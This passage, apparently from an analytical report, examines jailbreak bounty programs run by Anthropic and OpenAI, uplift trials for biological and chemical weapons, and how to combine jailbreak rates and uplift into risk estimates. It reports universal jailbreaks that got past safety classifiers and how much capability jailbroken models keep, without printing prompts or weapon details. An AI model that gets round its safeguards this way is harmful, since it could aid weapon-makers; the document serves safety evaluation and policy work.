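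The result also depends on how many queries Anthropic required a jailbreak to work on. Its paper on the prototype defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on the vast majority of queries in a domain, and its 2026 paper paraphrases this as "a majority". The program required success on all ten queries. If seven had been enough, nine reports would have qualified, from as many as 5% of the active participants. Those figures are probably too high, because Anthropic read the high-scoring answers and judged that many of them matched the grader's key terms without giving instructions anyone could follow.

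The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on claude.ai, so no customer used it. The test is best seen as evidence that a very strict classifier can withstand a few thousand hours of attack.

### The public demo of February 2025

Anthropic then put an improved and much less restrictive version online for a week and invited the public to break it. This time participants had to get answers to eight questions, all about chemical weapons. There was no prize at first, but on the third day Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to get all eight answers and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak.

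No participant got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four did so in the last two days, one of them a team of two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, because the second needed parts of an answer supplied to it and had to be changed for several questions. It decided that the other two did not meet its criteria, but paid all four participants, for a total of $55,000.

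During the demo, The Decoder (2025) reported that one participant had passed all eight levels and that, according to Anthropic's Jan Leike, nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. This was no longer true within days. Developers often make the same claim about models that they sell for months.

Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. Its chart also shows 339 people passing the first question, so the total probably leaves out those who tried it and failed.

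Breaking the demo was easier than a real attack would be in two ways. An automated grader told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, which a would-be weapon-maker could learn only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live service it could investigate suspicious accounts and patch weaknesses. However, a real attacker would have more than a week, and probably a stronger motive than a prize announced two days into the demo.

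### What no success among 183 people can show

Suppose each participant in the prototype test had the same chance, p, of finding a universal jailbreak, independently of the others. The chance that all 183 would fail is then (1 − p)^183. This drops to 5% when p is about 1.6%, so with 95% confidence p was no higher than that. The shortcut FAR.AI used for its random combinations gives almost the same limit, 3/183, or 1.64%.

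If each person has a 1.6% chance of succeeding, the odds are about even that at least one of 43 people will, and one success is enough if the technique then spreads. Each person's true chance could be far lower than 1.6%, or zero, because the calculation gives only an upper limit.

One of the demo's 339 participants (0.3%) found a universal jailbreak, and the same method gives an upper bound of about 1.4%. That is slightly lower than the upper bound for the prototype, which nobody broke, because more people attacked the demo. If each person attacking the prototype had had a 1-in-339 chance of success, the probability that all 183 would fail would have been 58%. If all four people who got eight answers are counted, the demo's rate is 1.2%, and at that rate the probability of no success among 183 is 11%. The prototype may well have been stronger, as its refusal rate suggests, but the two results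 don't establish it.

People in the prototype test spent about 26 hours each on average, compared with 11 in the demo, so the rate per hour also matters. Zero successes in 4,720 hours gives an upper limit of about one universal jailbreak per 1,600 hours. Ten people working full time would put in 1,600 hours in four weeks. If the prototype's true rate were the same as the demo's observed rate of one per 3,700 hours, the prototype test would still have had about a 28% chance of ending with none.

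These figures apply only to the prototype tested, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. Each replacement needs its own test. The figures are also averages, so they are a poor guide to what the most skilled specialists could do.

Attackers outside the program may be more motivated. The $95,000 paid comes to about $20 per estimated hour, too little to keep many professionals working, and a criminal group or a government could continue long after a bounty hunter would give up. Anthropic acknowledged that participants might have found more powerful attacks with enough incentive, since they could collect payment once an answer was half as detailed as the unguarded model's.

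A program also counts only reported jailbreaks. Someone who finds one may keep it for later, sell it or publish it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic has warned that a black market for jailbreaks could develop if researchers lack well-paid legitimate channels. The upper bound is therefore on the chance that someone finds and reports a jailbreak, and the chance that someone finds one could be higher.

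### Anthropic's later programs

In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of new, unreleased classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Participants came from the earlier program or applied for an invitation, and testing ended on 18 May. Four days later Anthropic moved them to a new program on Claude Opus 4, without reporting results from the Sonnet program.

The result probably appeared in Anthropic's January 2026 paper, which covers attacks on classifiers guarding the same model but does not name the program. The paper also gives results for three later systems. Anthropic used eight questions each time and counted a serious weakness whenever a single attack got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

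| Classifiers | Model guarded | Queries from testers | Serious weaknesses | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier reading both together | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap first screen, stronger second check | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Version using the model's internal activity | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

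The people who found the four universal jailbreaks of the first system reported taking an average of 27 hours. The one against the second system took 100 hours. Anthropic gives counts of queries but not of people, so the per-person calculation can't be repeated.

The trend is encouraging, especially because some of the rule changes should have helped the attackers. For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the top payment to $35,000, gave a larger share of the money to universal jailbreaks, and supplied sample questions with their grading rubrics. But Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, and the choice of questions matters. In the prototype test, more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest.

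The third system shows that a bounty can miss universal jailbreaks. Participants sent it 569,000 queries and found no jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions. Expert red-teamers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks, although Anthropic says this took substantial effort and automated tools. A developer with only the bounty result could truthfully have reported that no universal jailbreak had been found.

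Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) is the standing version, which also runs through HackerOne. It pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of biological questions, and gives participants free access to a copy of the company's most advanced model with its current classifiers. Anthropic also wants to test whether its monitoring detects the attacks. It does not appear to have published how many jailbreaks the standing program has found or how many of them the monitoring caught.

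### OpenAI's programs

OpenAI's programs have asked for a single prompt that gets through every question, starting from a new conversation.

| Start | Model | Questions | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10, biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10, biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, in the Codex desktop app only | 5, biology | $25,000 |
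| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | biology, number not announced | $50,000 |

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) covered an already released version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks for the user. It offered its top reward only for the first universal jailbreak, and $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten questions with several different prompts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same prizes but also required that the prompt not set off OpenAI's moderation.

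OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five and no longer listed the $10,000 prize, offering only discretionary awards for partial wins. In July OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a standing program and doubled the reward. All four programs required participants to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Finding a single prompt that works for every question is harder than meeting the standard in Anthropic's 2025 demo, which let participants adjust a universal jailbreak between questions. A person planning real harm could use several prompts, a method for which OpenAI once offered $10,000. If OpenAI did announce that nobody had claimed the top reward, that would be little evidence about whether such a person could succeed.

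OpenAI has made no such announcement, so readers can't tell whether its results are good. The doubled reward is equally consistent with nobody having won and with OpenAI having found the submissions useful and wanting more. Readers also can't do a calculation like the one for Anthropic's prototype, because they don't have the number of participants, the hours they spent or the number of questions they got answered.

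In November 2026 OpenAI raised the maximum payment in its separate program for software vulnerabilities to $172,000, more than three times what it offers for a universal biology jailbreak (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The comparison is rough because the larger sum is for exceptional critical findings, but the gap matters for a jailbreak program that relies on money to attract people who might otherwise sell what they find.

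### What a bounty grades

Bounty programs test how hard it is to get past the safeguards. They don't measure uplift, because participants win by obtaining answers and no program tests whether those answers add anything to the baseline.

Anthropic's graders compared each answer with what Claude would have written without safeguards. A full score therefore means that the jailbreak recovered the model's own ability. It doesn't measure how much that ability would help an attacker, so the same jailbreak against a far more capable model would earn the same score. The paper on the prototype suggests that Anthropic did not yet think the ability would help much, because it describes the classifiers as reducing weapons risks "once these risks become substantial".

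The score can also be too high. Participants often got past the classifiers by changing Anthropic's question into a somewhat different one. Even a version of Claude without safeguards gave a passing answer to only about 16% of a sample of their prompts.

Jailbreaks can also make the model less capable. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, where random guessing would score 25%. The model normally scored 74.2%, and its score fell to 49% and 32.3% under two jailbreaks. These losses support the marginal-uplift case, but one jailbreak preserved more of the model's ability than the other, and Anthropic expects attackers to develop new methods that preserve more of it. A bounty that pays for detail is a better test than one that pays for any answer, because it gives participants a reason to look for those methods.

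### Disputes over secrecy, grading and entry

Readers mostly can't check a developer's account of its bounty program because participants can't freely disclose what they found. Members of Anthropic's standing program may say that it exists and that they belong to it, but they need the company's consent to disclose any jailbreak, including one that Anthropic has already fixed. OpenAI's confidentiality agreements for its programs on ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

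Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that these terms do more to protect the companies' reputations than to protect the public. A participant who finds a technique that also works on other companies' models may not be free to warn those companies, and the terms can also keep governments from hearing about it. The long-standing convention among software researchers was to keep a flaw quiet for a few months while the company fixed it, tell other affected parties privately, and then publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also describe critical Hacker News comments about the GPT-5.5 program, including one from a user who was interested in the work but found the agreement too demanding.

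The two critics accept that a jailbreak needs to stay secret until it is fixed, since anyone could copy a published one that still works. Keeping biology questions and rubrics secret also makes sense, since together they show which information a weapon-maker would need, and a leak would ruin the test for a developer that reuses its questions. Even after a fix, a close variation of the technique may still work, or another company's model may still be vulnerable.

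None of this explains why a company should keep the number of successful reports secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that agreements continue to keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and allow reports to governments and other affected developers. These changes would reduce security only slightly. Anthropic has shown that it can publish bad results, including the universal jailbreak of its demo and the four against the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without making the techniques easy to repeat. But it chose what to publish and when. If the four came from the May 2025 program, the public waited about eight months to learn of them.

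The second dispute is over grading. Anthropic's standing program pays for jailbreaks that reveal substantial harmful information, which Anthropic judges by its "sole criteria and discretion". Barton-Cooper and Gleave say developers have an incentive to grade reports low because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Participants cannot appeal a rejected report to an independent body.

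Anthropic's record on this is mixed. In the demo, it ruled that two of the four people who had obtained every answer did not have universal jailbreaks, but it explained the decision and paid them anyway. In the prototype test, it discounted a seemingly complete success because of the bug, and published that decision too. Both decisions were reasonable, but both improved the headline result. The critics want developers to publish a rubric detailed enough for a specialist to apply, with appeals to an independent expert. Tom's Hardware reports that the Frontier Model Forum's draft severity scale is meant to work across companies, which would help make grades more consistent. But it covers only cyberattacks, and it wouldn't remove the conflict of interest if each developer still scores its own failures.

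People outside the programs have even fewer options. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the nonprofit MATS, emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI all exclude jailbreaks from any programs they have for reporting security flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI accept reports, but people they turn down, or who won't sign the required agreement, have no safe way to report biology jailbreaks they find themselves. Since May 2025, Anthropic has also accepted reports of universal biology jailbreaks that people come across on public sites, but this helps only after the technique is public.

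Anthropic said that it kept its May 2025 program invitation-only so that it could give timely feedback. A better reason to vet participants is that feedback on whether an answer about a weapon is detailed enough gives them dangerous information that an ordinary attacker lacks. Vetting also limits abuse of free access. Anthropic leaves some users out of its query counts because they may have been using the program for something other than red-teaming. These reasons justify careful screening, but not limiting a test to one product or a few weeks, as several of the programs did.

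Developers may also have fewer skilled testers to choose from. Matt Fredrikson is chief executive of Gray Swan, which runs public contests in which people try to make models break their rules. He told Fortune that when the contests began in September 2024, clever participants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports his view that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work, because attacking models that act on their own takes more technical skill. Fredrikson sells this kind of testing, so he benefits if it seems scarce. But if he is right, a bounty program could receive few reports because safeguards are stronger or because fewer people are trying, and restrictive agreements make the shortage of testers worse.

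Anthropic already runs a more open program for cybersecurity than for biology. After the US government suspended access to Fable 5 in June 2026, the company set up a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish their findings on a schedule agreed with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference is due to outside pressure rather than to the severity of the risks.

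The difference in subject may also explain part of why researchers can publish cyber jailbreaks but not biology ones. Companies can patch a software flaw after a jailbreak reveals it, whereas nobody can withdraw a published method for making a pathogen. That is a reason to keep the answers secret, but it applies much less to a general statement that someone broke the safeguards and Anthropic repaired them. The biology program pays researchers but requires their silence, while the cyber program lets them publish but doesn't pay them. The lack of payment matters because some of the jailbreaks in Anthropic's paid programs took 30 to 100 hours to find.

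## Measuring what a jailbroken model adds to public information

Researchers run uplift trials because bounty programs don't measure uplift. They recruit people with similar backgrounds, randomly assign them to two groups, and give both groups the same task. One group can use the internet, and the other can use both the internet and the model. Graders then score the results, ideally without knowing which group produced them, and the difference between the groups' scores is the measured uplift.

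Anthropic says it compares its models with the internet because the internet is the most easily accessible alternative. In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic counts help as uplift only if an attacker couldn't have got it from other sources.

Trials are slow and expensive, so developers mostly give models quizzes instead. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had passed expert scores on most public biology quizzes and were close to the maximum score. But a quiz can't show whether a person could use the answers. Epoch AI concluded that the existing tests were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, largely because the tests measured too little, and that trials with physical tasks were probably necessary. *Human uplift trials* (2025), a survey of seven developers by the Future of Life Institute,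 a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that only Anthropic had reported a trial with human participants.

### Ratios and differences

Suppose 1% of people with only the internet complete a task, compared with 5% of people who also have the model. The model makes success five times as likely, which sounds alarming, but the difference of 4 percentage points sounds reassuring because the model changes the outcome for only about 4 people in 100.

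The difference between success rates with and without the model is more useful for counting harm. If the model raises the rate from 1% to 5%, 50 of every 1,000 people who try succeed instead of 10. The ratio between the rates is easier to apply to the real world, where far fewer attempts succeed than in a trial. A model that makes success five times as likely in a trial might do the same for an attacker whose chance is one in a million, but it's hard to believe that it would add 4 percentage points to that chance. It's hard to check whether the ratio carries over, though.

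Ratios are unstable when the control group rarely succeeds, because one extra success there can halve the ratio. They also have a ceiling, so if half the control group succeeds, the ratio cannot exceed 2, however much the model helps.

### The planning trial for Claude Opus 4

For the Claude Opus 4 system card, published in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial on planning a biological attack. Groups of 8 to 10 people, hired through two contractors, had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

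| Group | Average score | Ratio to control | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 | 17 points |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 | 38 points |

Anthropic's threat analysis treated a ratio of 2.8 or less as acceptable, and a ratio of at least 5 or a difference of at least 80 points as a significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but so close to it that Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the company's weapons threshold. Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards as a precaution.

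Because the control group scored 25%, even a perfect score would have given a ratio of 4 and a difference of 75 points, short of both upper marks. The trial could therefore have cleared a model or been inconclusive, but it could not have shown that a model posed significant additional risk by Anthropic's own definition.

Whether a model stays below the lower mark depends heavily on how well the control group happened to do. If those few people had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio for Opus 4 would have been about 2.9 and the model would have failed, even though the people using it had done no better. A very helpful model could also pass because the mark is a ratio. One that raised scores from 35% to 95% would have a ratio of only 2.7.

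A rubric score also doesn't measure the chance of success. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, so no one in any group produced a plan that would work. Anthropic calls written trials substantially weaker proxies for a real attack, which also takes materials, persistence and hands-on skill, or tacit knowledge.

### The laboratory trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help with hands-on skill by having 153 novices work in a laboratory for eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Both groups first had four hours of training in using language models.

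Together, the tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that doesn't cause disease. Participants got objectives but no protocols, and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each participant was in.

The models were the leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in the summer of 2025, with safety classifiers switched off. They included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 at the start, and GPT-5 for the last two weeks.

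The researchers preregistered completion of the three central tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus) as their main measure. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79 and a difference of −1.4 percentage points. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models seriously hindering people or raising their success rate to about 17%.

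The trial was too small to show that there was "no uplift", though people often summarise a result like this that way. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

The researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at about 85%. If the statistical model is right, a ratio above about 2.6 is unlikely. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than a measure registered in advance.

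Other results also suggest modest help. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days earlier on average. The model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. However, it did no better at ordering the right materials for assembling DNA, because models often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single model.

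The upper limit of 2.6 is easy to misuse in a case for deployment. It applies to novices using models from mid-2025 in a laboratory that others had equipped and stocked. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since newer models, better interfaces or more experienced users could change it. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had one representative on its advisory board, though the researchers say funders had no authority over the design. Blind grading and advance registration make the trial the most careful public evidence so far, even though its main result is weak.

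Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that novices would succeed 12% of the time without models and 27% with them, overestimating both the success rates and how much models would help. This matters because developers now rely heavily on expert opinion to judge uplift from newer models.

### Novices and experts

According to the news outlet WDBO, Anthropic said in September 2026 that its 2025 models were "well below the threshold" for helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The safeguards on those models were therefore mostly meant to stop novices.

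Anthropic's assessment is different for its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In their June 2026 card, the company said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could likely speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel bioweapons and materially raise their chances of success. It still judged that the model could not replace most forms of world-class expertise, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

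The trials behind these statements are small. In chemistry, seven people with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reported significant uplift for the group with the model, but a control group of three is too small to give a reliable ratio. In biology, five teams of three people used the model to construct attack scenarios. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps.

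Two results from April 2026 show a similar pattern for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. *RSP Evaluations*, an unofficial summary of that model's system card, reports that in a virology planning trial the control group averaged 0.27 and the highest average was 0.68, about 2.5 times as high. A companion page, *CB Threat Models*, reports that in a separate trial graders found no plan that the model had contributed to substantially and that could credibly be carried out.

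Mythos Preview's ratio of 2.5 almost equals Claude Opus 4's a year earlier, although Mythos Preview was far more capable. The tasks and rubrics differed, and a control score of 0.27 caps the ratio at 3.7, so the similar ratios may not mean that uplift had stopped growing.

The June card describes a harmless exercise in which six biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all the teams with one. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

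However, no team worked without the model, so the time saved is an estimate and the specialists' usual advantage is an assumption. When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 with five teams, the specialists did slightly better, though graders could not reliably tell whose work was whose. If this carries over to weapons, the people who gain most may be trained scientists working just outside their own field, whom a trial of undergraduates would miss.

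For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also had experts rate uplift from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means no useful information beyond textbooks and simple web searches, 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, and 4 means rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert might provide. The biologists' median score was 2. Two of the three chemists found the model about as good as a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. Because there were only three chemists and they disagreed this much, the true value for chemistry is almost unknown.

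An outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed with Anthropic that the model probably can't replace scarce experts. But it criticised the company for relying on subjective ratings from possibly fewer than ten experts and for not having a third party check its conclusion. Because the review had only the public evidence, it could judge Anthropic's reasoning plausible but could not confirm the company's data.

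Experts probably get more from a model partly because they can tell when it is wrong. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 gave overoptimistic plans and sometimes got the scale wrong by a factor of ten or more. People who knew enough to challenge the model tended to catch these errors, while others carried them forward. The novices in the laboratory trial had the same problem with reagents.

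The same uplift ratio adds less risk per novice than per expert team, because novices start from a lower chance of success. Suppose a model triples a novice's chance from 0.1% to 0.3% and raises an expert team's chance from 20% to 30%. The novice's ratio is twice as large, but the expert team gains 10 percentage points and the novice only 0.2. In this example, one expert team adds as much expected harm as 50 novices. A developer that reports only the novice ratio, or says only that uplift is limited, omits what readers need to know about experts. Anthropic addressed both groups for its smaller model Claude Sonnet 5. It judged uplift to be limited for people who otherwise lacked the ability to develop weapons, but was uncertain how much the model might speed up people with expertise.

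### What survives a jailbreak

All the trials so far gave people a model with some or all of its safeguards removed, whereas the marginal-uplift case concerns the answers that leak from a model whose safeguards are on. A trial with full access still gives an upper limit on how much those answers help, because if an unguarded model barely helps, a jailbroken one is unlikely to help more. This argument was reasonable for the models of early 2025. It fails for Mythos 5 because Anthropic says the unguarded model would help well-resourced teams. The developer then has to show that the leaked answers are much less useful than full access.

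*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a 2025 post from FAR.AI, argues that developers should always publish test results both with and without safeguards. In its example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75% on a quiz about hazardous chemistry. When the researchers rewrote the questions as dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. Based on the quiz alone, the two models would have looked equally dangerous. Compliance rates don't measure uplift either, because they don't show whether the answers were any good.

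Several research groups have tried to measure how much worse a model's answers become under a jailbreak. It is hard to grade weapons instructions, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, which have known answers, and then jailbroke them. They compared the accuracy of the jailbroken answers with that of the original model:

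quality loss = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ original accuracy

If the original model gets 90% of the questions right and the jailbroken one gets 45%, the loss in accuracy is 50%. The calculation counts only questions the jailbroken model answered, so a jailbreak that rarely works can still have a small loss. Across eight jailbreaks, the loss ranged from almost nothing to 92%, with no clear relation to how often a jailbreak got past the refusals. Nikolić and colleagues also found that larger versions of the same model lost about as much as smaller ones.

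Newer results suggest that jailbroken models can keep most of their capabilities, contrary to earlier evidence that their answers are weak. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks, mostly from bounty hunters and professional testers, on five biology benchmarks. The average performance loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. The strongest jailbreak reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only about 2%. Even with jailbreaks applied, Opus 4.6 scored higher than an unjailbroken Claude Sonnet 4.5 on every benchmark.

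The two studies disagree about whether better models lose less capability when jailbroken, probably because they tested different models and jailbreaks. Nikolić and colleagues mainly compared sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. Zhu and colleagues compared Claude models from different generations, and many of their jailbreaks required skill that the weaker models lacked. Zhu and colleagues' result is more recent and more relevant to current models. It also deserves some extra weight because they work for Anthropic, and their finding is contrary to the company's interest in showing a large loss.

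Jailbroken models still lose some performance on harder work. The average loss across all the Claude models was 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a multi-step task, the average loss for a version of Opus 4.6 was 40%. Since serious attacks need long chains of work, developers might fairly argue that jailbroken answers help attackers less than quiz results suggest. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless recommend that safety cases not rely on a meaningful loss, and that developers test each combination of model, jailbreak and task before discounting the risk. Their study used harmless biology questions and a single developer's models.

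A loss in quality also reduces uplift by a larger share than it reduces the score. In the Opus 4 planning trial, people with the model scored 63% and people without it scored 25%. If a jailbreak cut the 63% score by 33.1%, the score would fall to 42% and the uplift would fall from 38 points to 17, a loss of more than half. A 7.7% cut would leave a score of 58% and an uplift of 33 points, and a 60% cut would leave no uplift. These figures assume that people's scores fall in proportion to the model's accuracy, which nobody has shown, but they illustrate why the size of the loss matters so much to the marginal-uplift case.

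The loss figures from multiple-choice tests are also too low, because guessing earns marks. The jailbreak that cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on science questions from 74.2% to 49% caused a 34% loss by the formula above. But guessing scores 25%, so the model lost 51% of its advantage over guessing. A model that guessed every answer would show a loss of only 66%.

A direct test would have three groups: one with only the internet, one that also had an unguarded model, and one that also had the guarded model and a working jailbreak. If the third group did no better than the first, the developer would have good evidence that the jailbreak was harmless. None of the trials described here includes the third group. This test would have to give participants dangerous material, but existing trials with unguarded models already do that.

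### Choosing the baseline

In all of these trials, the control group can use the internet but not AI. Hong and colleagues even blocked the AI summaries in search results. A real attacker in 2026 can use many other models, so these trials measure the uplift from AI in general, not from adding one more model. Developers and researchers can choose from several other baselines.

| Baseline | Who uses it | What it does to the measured uplift |
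|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and simple web searches | Anthropic, for its expert ratings from 0 to 4 | Makes it largest |
| The internet without AI | Anthropic's planning trials; Hong and colleagues | Counts the help from all AI models together |
| Tools available in 2023 | Anthropic, for the weapons threshold it applied to Claude Opus 4 | Keeps the comparison fixed as models improve |
| Existing security tools | The Frontier Model Forum, for cyber jailbreaks | Cuts it to zero if a scanner finds the same flaw |
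| The developer's older models | Anthropic, when it defended Fable 5 in June 2026 | Counts only the gain since the last model |
| Rivals' models | Anthropic, in its August 2026 risk report | Depends on how well rivals guard their models |
| Open-weight models | None of the trials described here | Counts only what closed models do better |

The Opus 4 trial shows that the same leak could look serious or minor depending on the baseline, and both comparisons are valid. The model's uplift was 38 points (a ratio of 2.53) compared with the internet, and 21 points (a ratio of 1.5) compared with Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released at the same time under lighter safeguards. The 21-point gap may be overstated, because the people testing Sonnet 4 used an early and probably weaker version.

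The right baseline for deciding whether to release a model is the best alternative that an attacker could and would use. The total danger from AI is better judged against a fixed point, such as the tools of 2023. Developers who judge it against the best current alternative can underestimate it, because that baseline rises as new models are released.

The best alternative also depends on the attacker. A security scanner is a fair baseline for a professional who can interpret its output, but a novice may need a model to explain the flaw and what to do with it. An expert biologist already has colleagues and the published literature, so a model that gathers that literature helps them less than it would help a newcomer, unless they are short of time. When a developer reports that a jailbroken answer matched public information, readers need to know who would have had to find and understand that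 information, and how long it would have taken.

Whether a rival's model is available to an attacker also depends on whether the attacker can get past its safeguards. FAR.AI found Grok 4.5 easy to jailbreak in most domains but not in biology, so a developer could reasonably treat a jailbroken Grok 4.5 as available to cyber attackers, but not to someone seeking help with biology. Jailbreaking also lowers the quality of the rival model's answers, so comparing one company's jailbroken answers with another's ordinary ones would overstate what the attacker already has.

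Open-weight models need no such allowance for lost quality, because users can train the refusals away, and Nikolić and colleagues found that this barely reduced the accuracy of the models they tested. They are therefore the most dependable baseline for an attacker with some technical skill. A jailbroken closed model adds little if an open-weight model gives answers of the same quality, but it adds a good deal if it is well ahead even after the jailbreak lowers its quality. Measuring the difference would take a trial in which the control group has the best open-weight model, which would be easier to arrange than the laboratory trial.

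Reporting more than one baseline would remove much of the temptation to choose a flattering one. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives both the absolute risk from the company's models and the marginal risk given that everyone else's models exist.

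## Combining the rate and the uplift into a risk estimate

To turn a jailbreak rate and an uplift figure into a risk, a developer also needs to know how many people will try to do harm. The simplest way to combine the three is to multiply:

added successes = attempts × chance that an attacker gets a working jailbreak × (success rate with the model − success rate at the baseline)

Multiplying the result by the average damage per success gives the expected harm that the model adds. The worked examples below use invented figures to show how the terms interact.

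Suppose 200 people a year attempt a certain kind of attack, 1% would succeed without the model, and 3% would succeed with its full help. If 10% of the 200 get a working jailbreak, the model adds 200 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.4 successes a year to the two that would have happened anyway. With no safeguards, it would add four.

The safeguards remove 90% of the added risk in this example. That percentage would be the same for any number of attempts or size of uplift, because those terms cancel when the developer compares the risk with and without safeguards. A developer can therefore work out this percentage without knowing how many attackers there are, but it needs every term to judge whether the remaining 0.4 is small enough.

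The 10% is a chance per attacker over a whole attempt, but developers mostly publish success rates per prompt. By the earlier arithmetic on Anthropic's 2025 figure, 4.4% per prompt could mean 10% or 95% per attacker. In this example, those rates would give 0.4 or 3.8 added successes.

A published jailbreak raises every attacker's chance of getting past the safeguards at once. If 80% of attackers can use it and the developer takes a month to fix it, about 17 attempts fall in that month and the model adds about 0.27 expected successes, compared with 0.03 in an ordinary month. If the fix takes three months, the model adds 0.8, twice the total for a normal year. Published jailbreaks account for a larger share of the remaining risk when the safeguards are better on ordinary days, so a developer with strong classifiers should worry most about how fast it can fix a published jailbreak.

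The formula goes wrong if the developer averages over very different attackers. The earlier uplift example had 180 novices, whose chance of success rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, and 20 expert teams, whose chance rises from 20% to 30%. If all the expert teams can get a jailbreak and none of the novices can, the average jailbreak chance is 10% and the average uplift is 1.18 percentage points. Multiplying these averages by the 200 attackers gives 0.24 added successes. Calculating each group separately gives two, more than eight times as many. People with money and skill are probably more likely both to get a jailbreak and to make good use of it, so a calculation from averages will tend to be too low.

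Errors in the estimates also multiply. If the estimates of attempts, jailbreak chance and uplift could each be three times too high or too low, the true answer to the first example could be anywhere from 0.015 to 10.8. Independent errors would partly offset each other, which narrows the likely range to roughly 0.06 to 2.7, still a factor of 45.

### When the baseline rises

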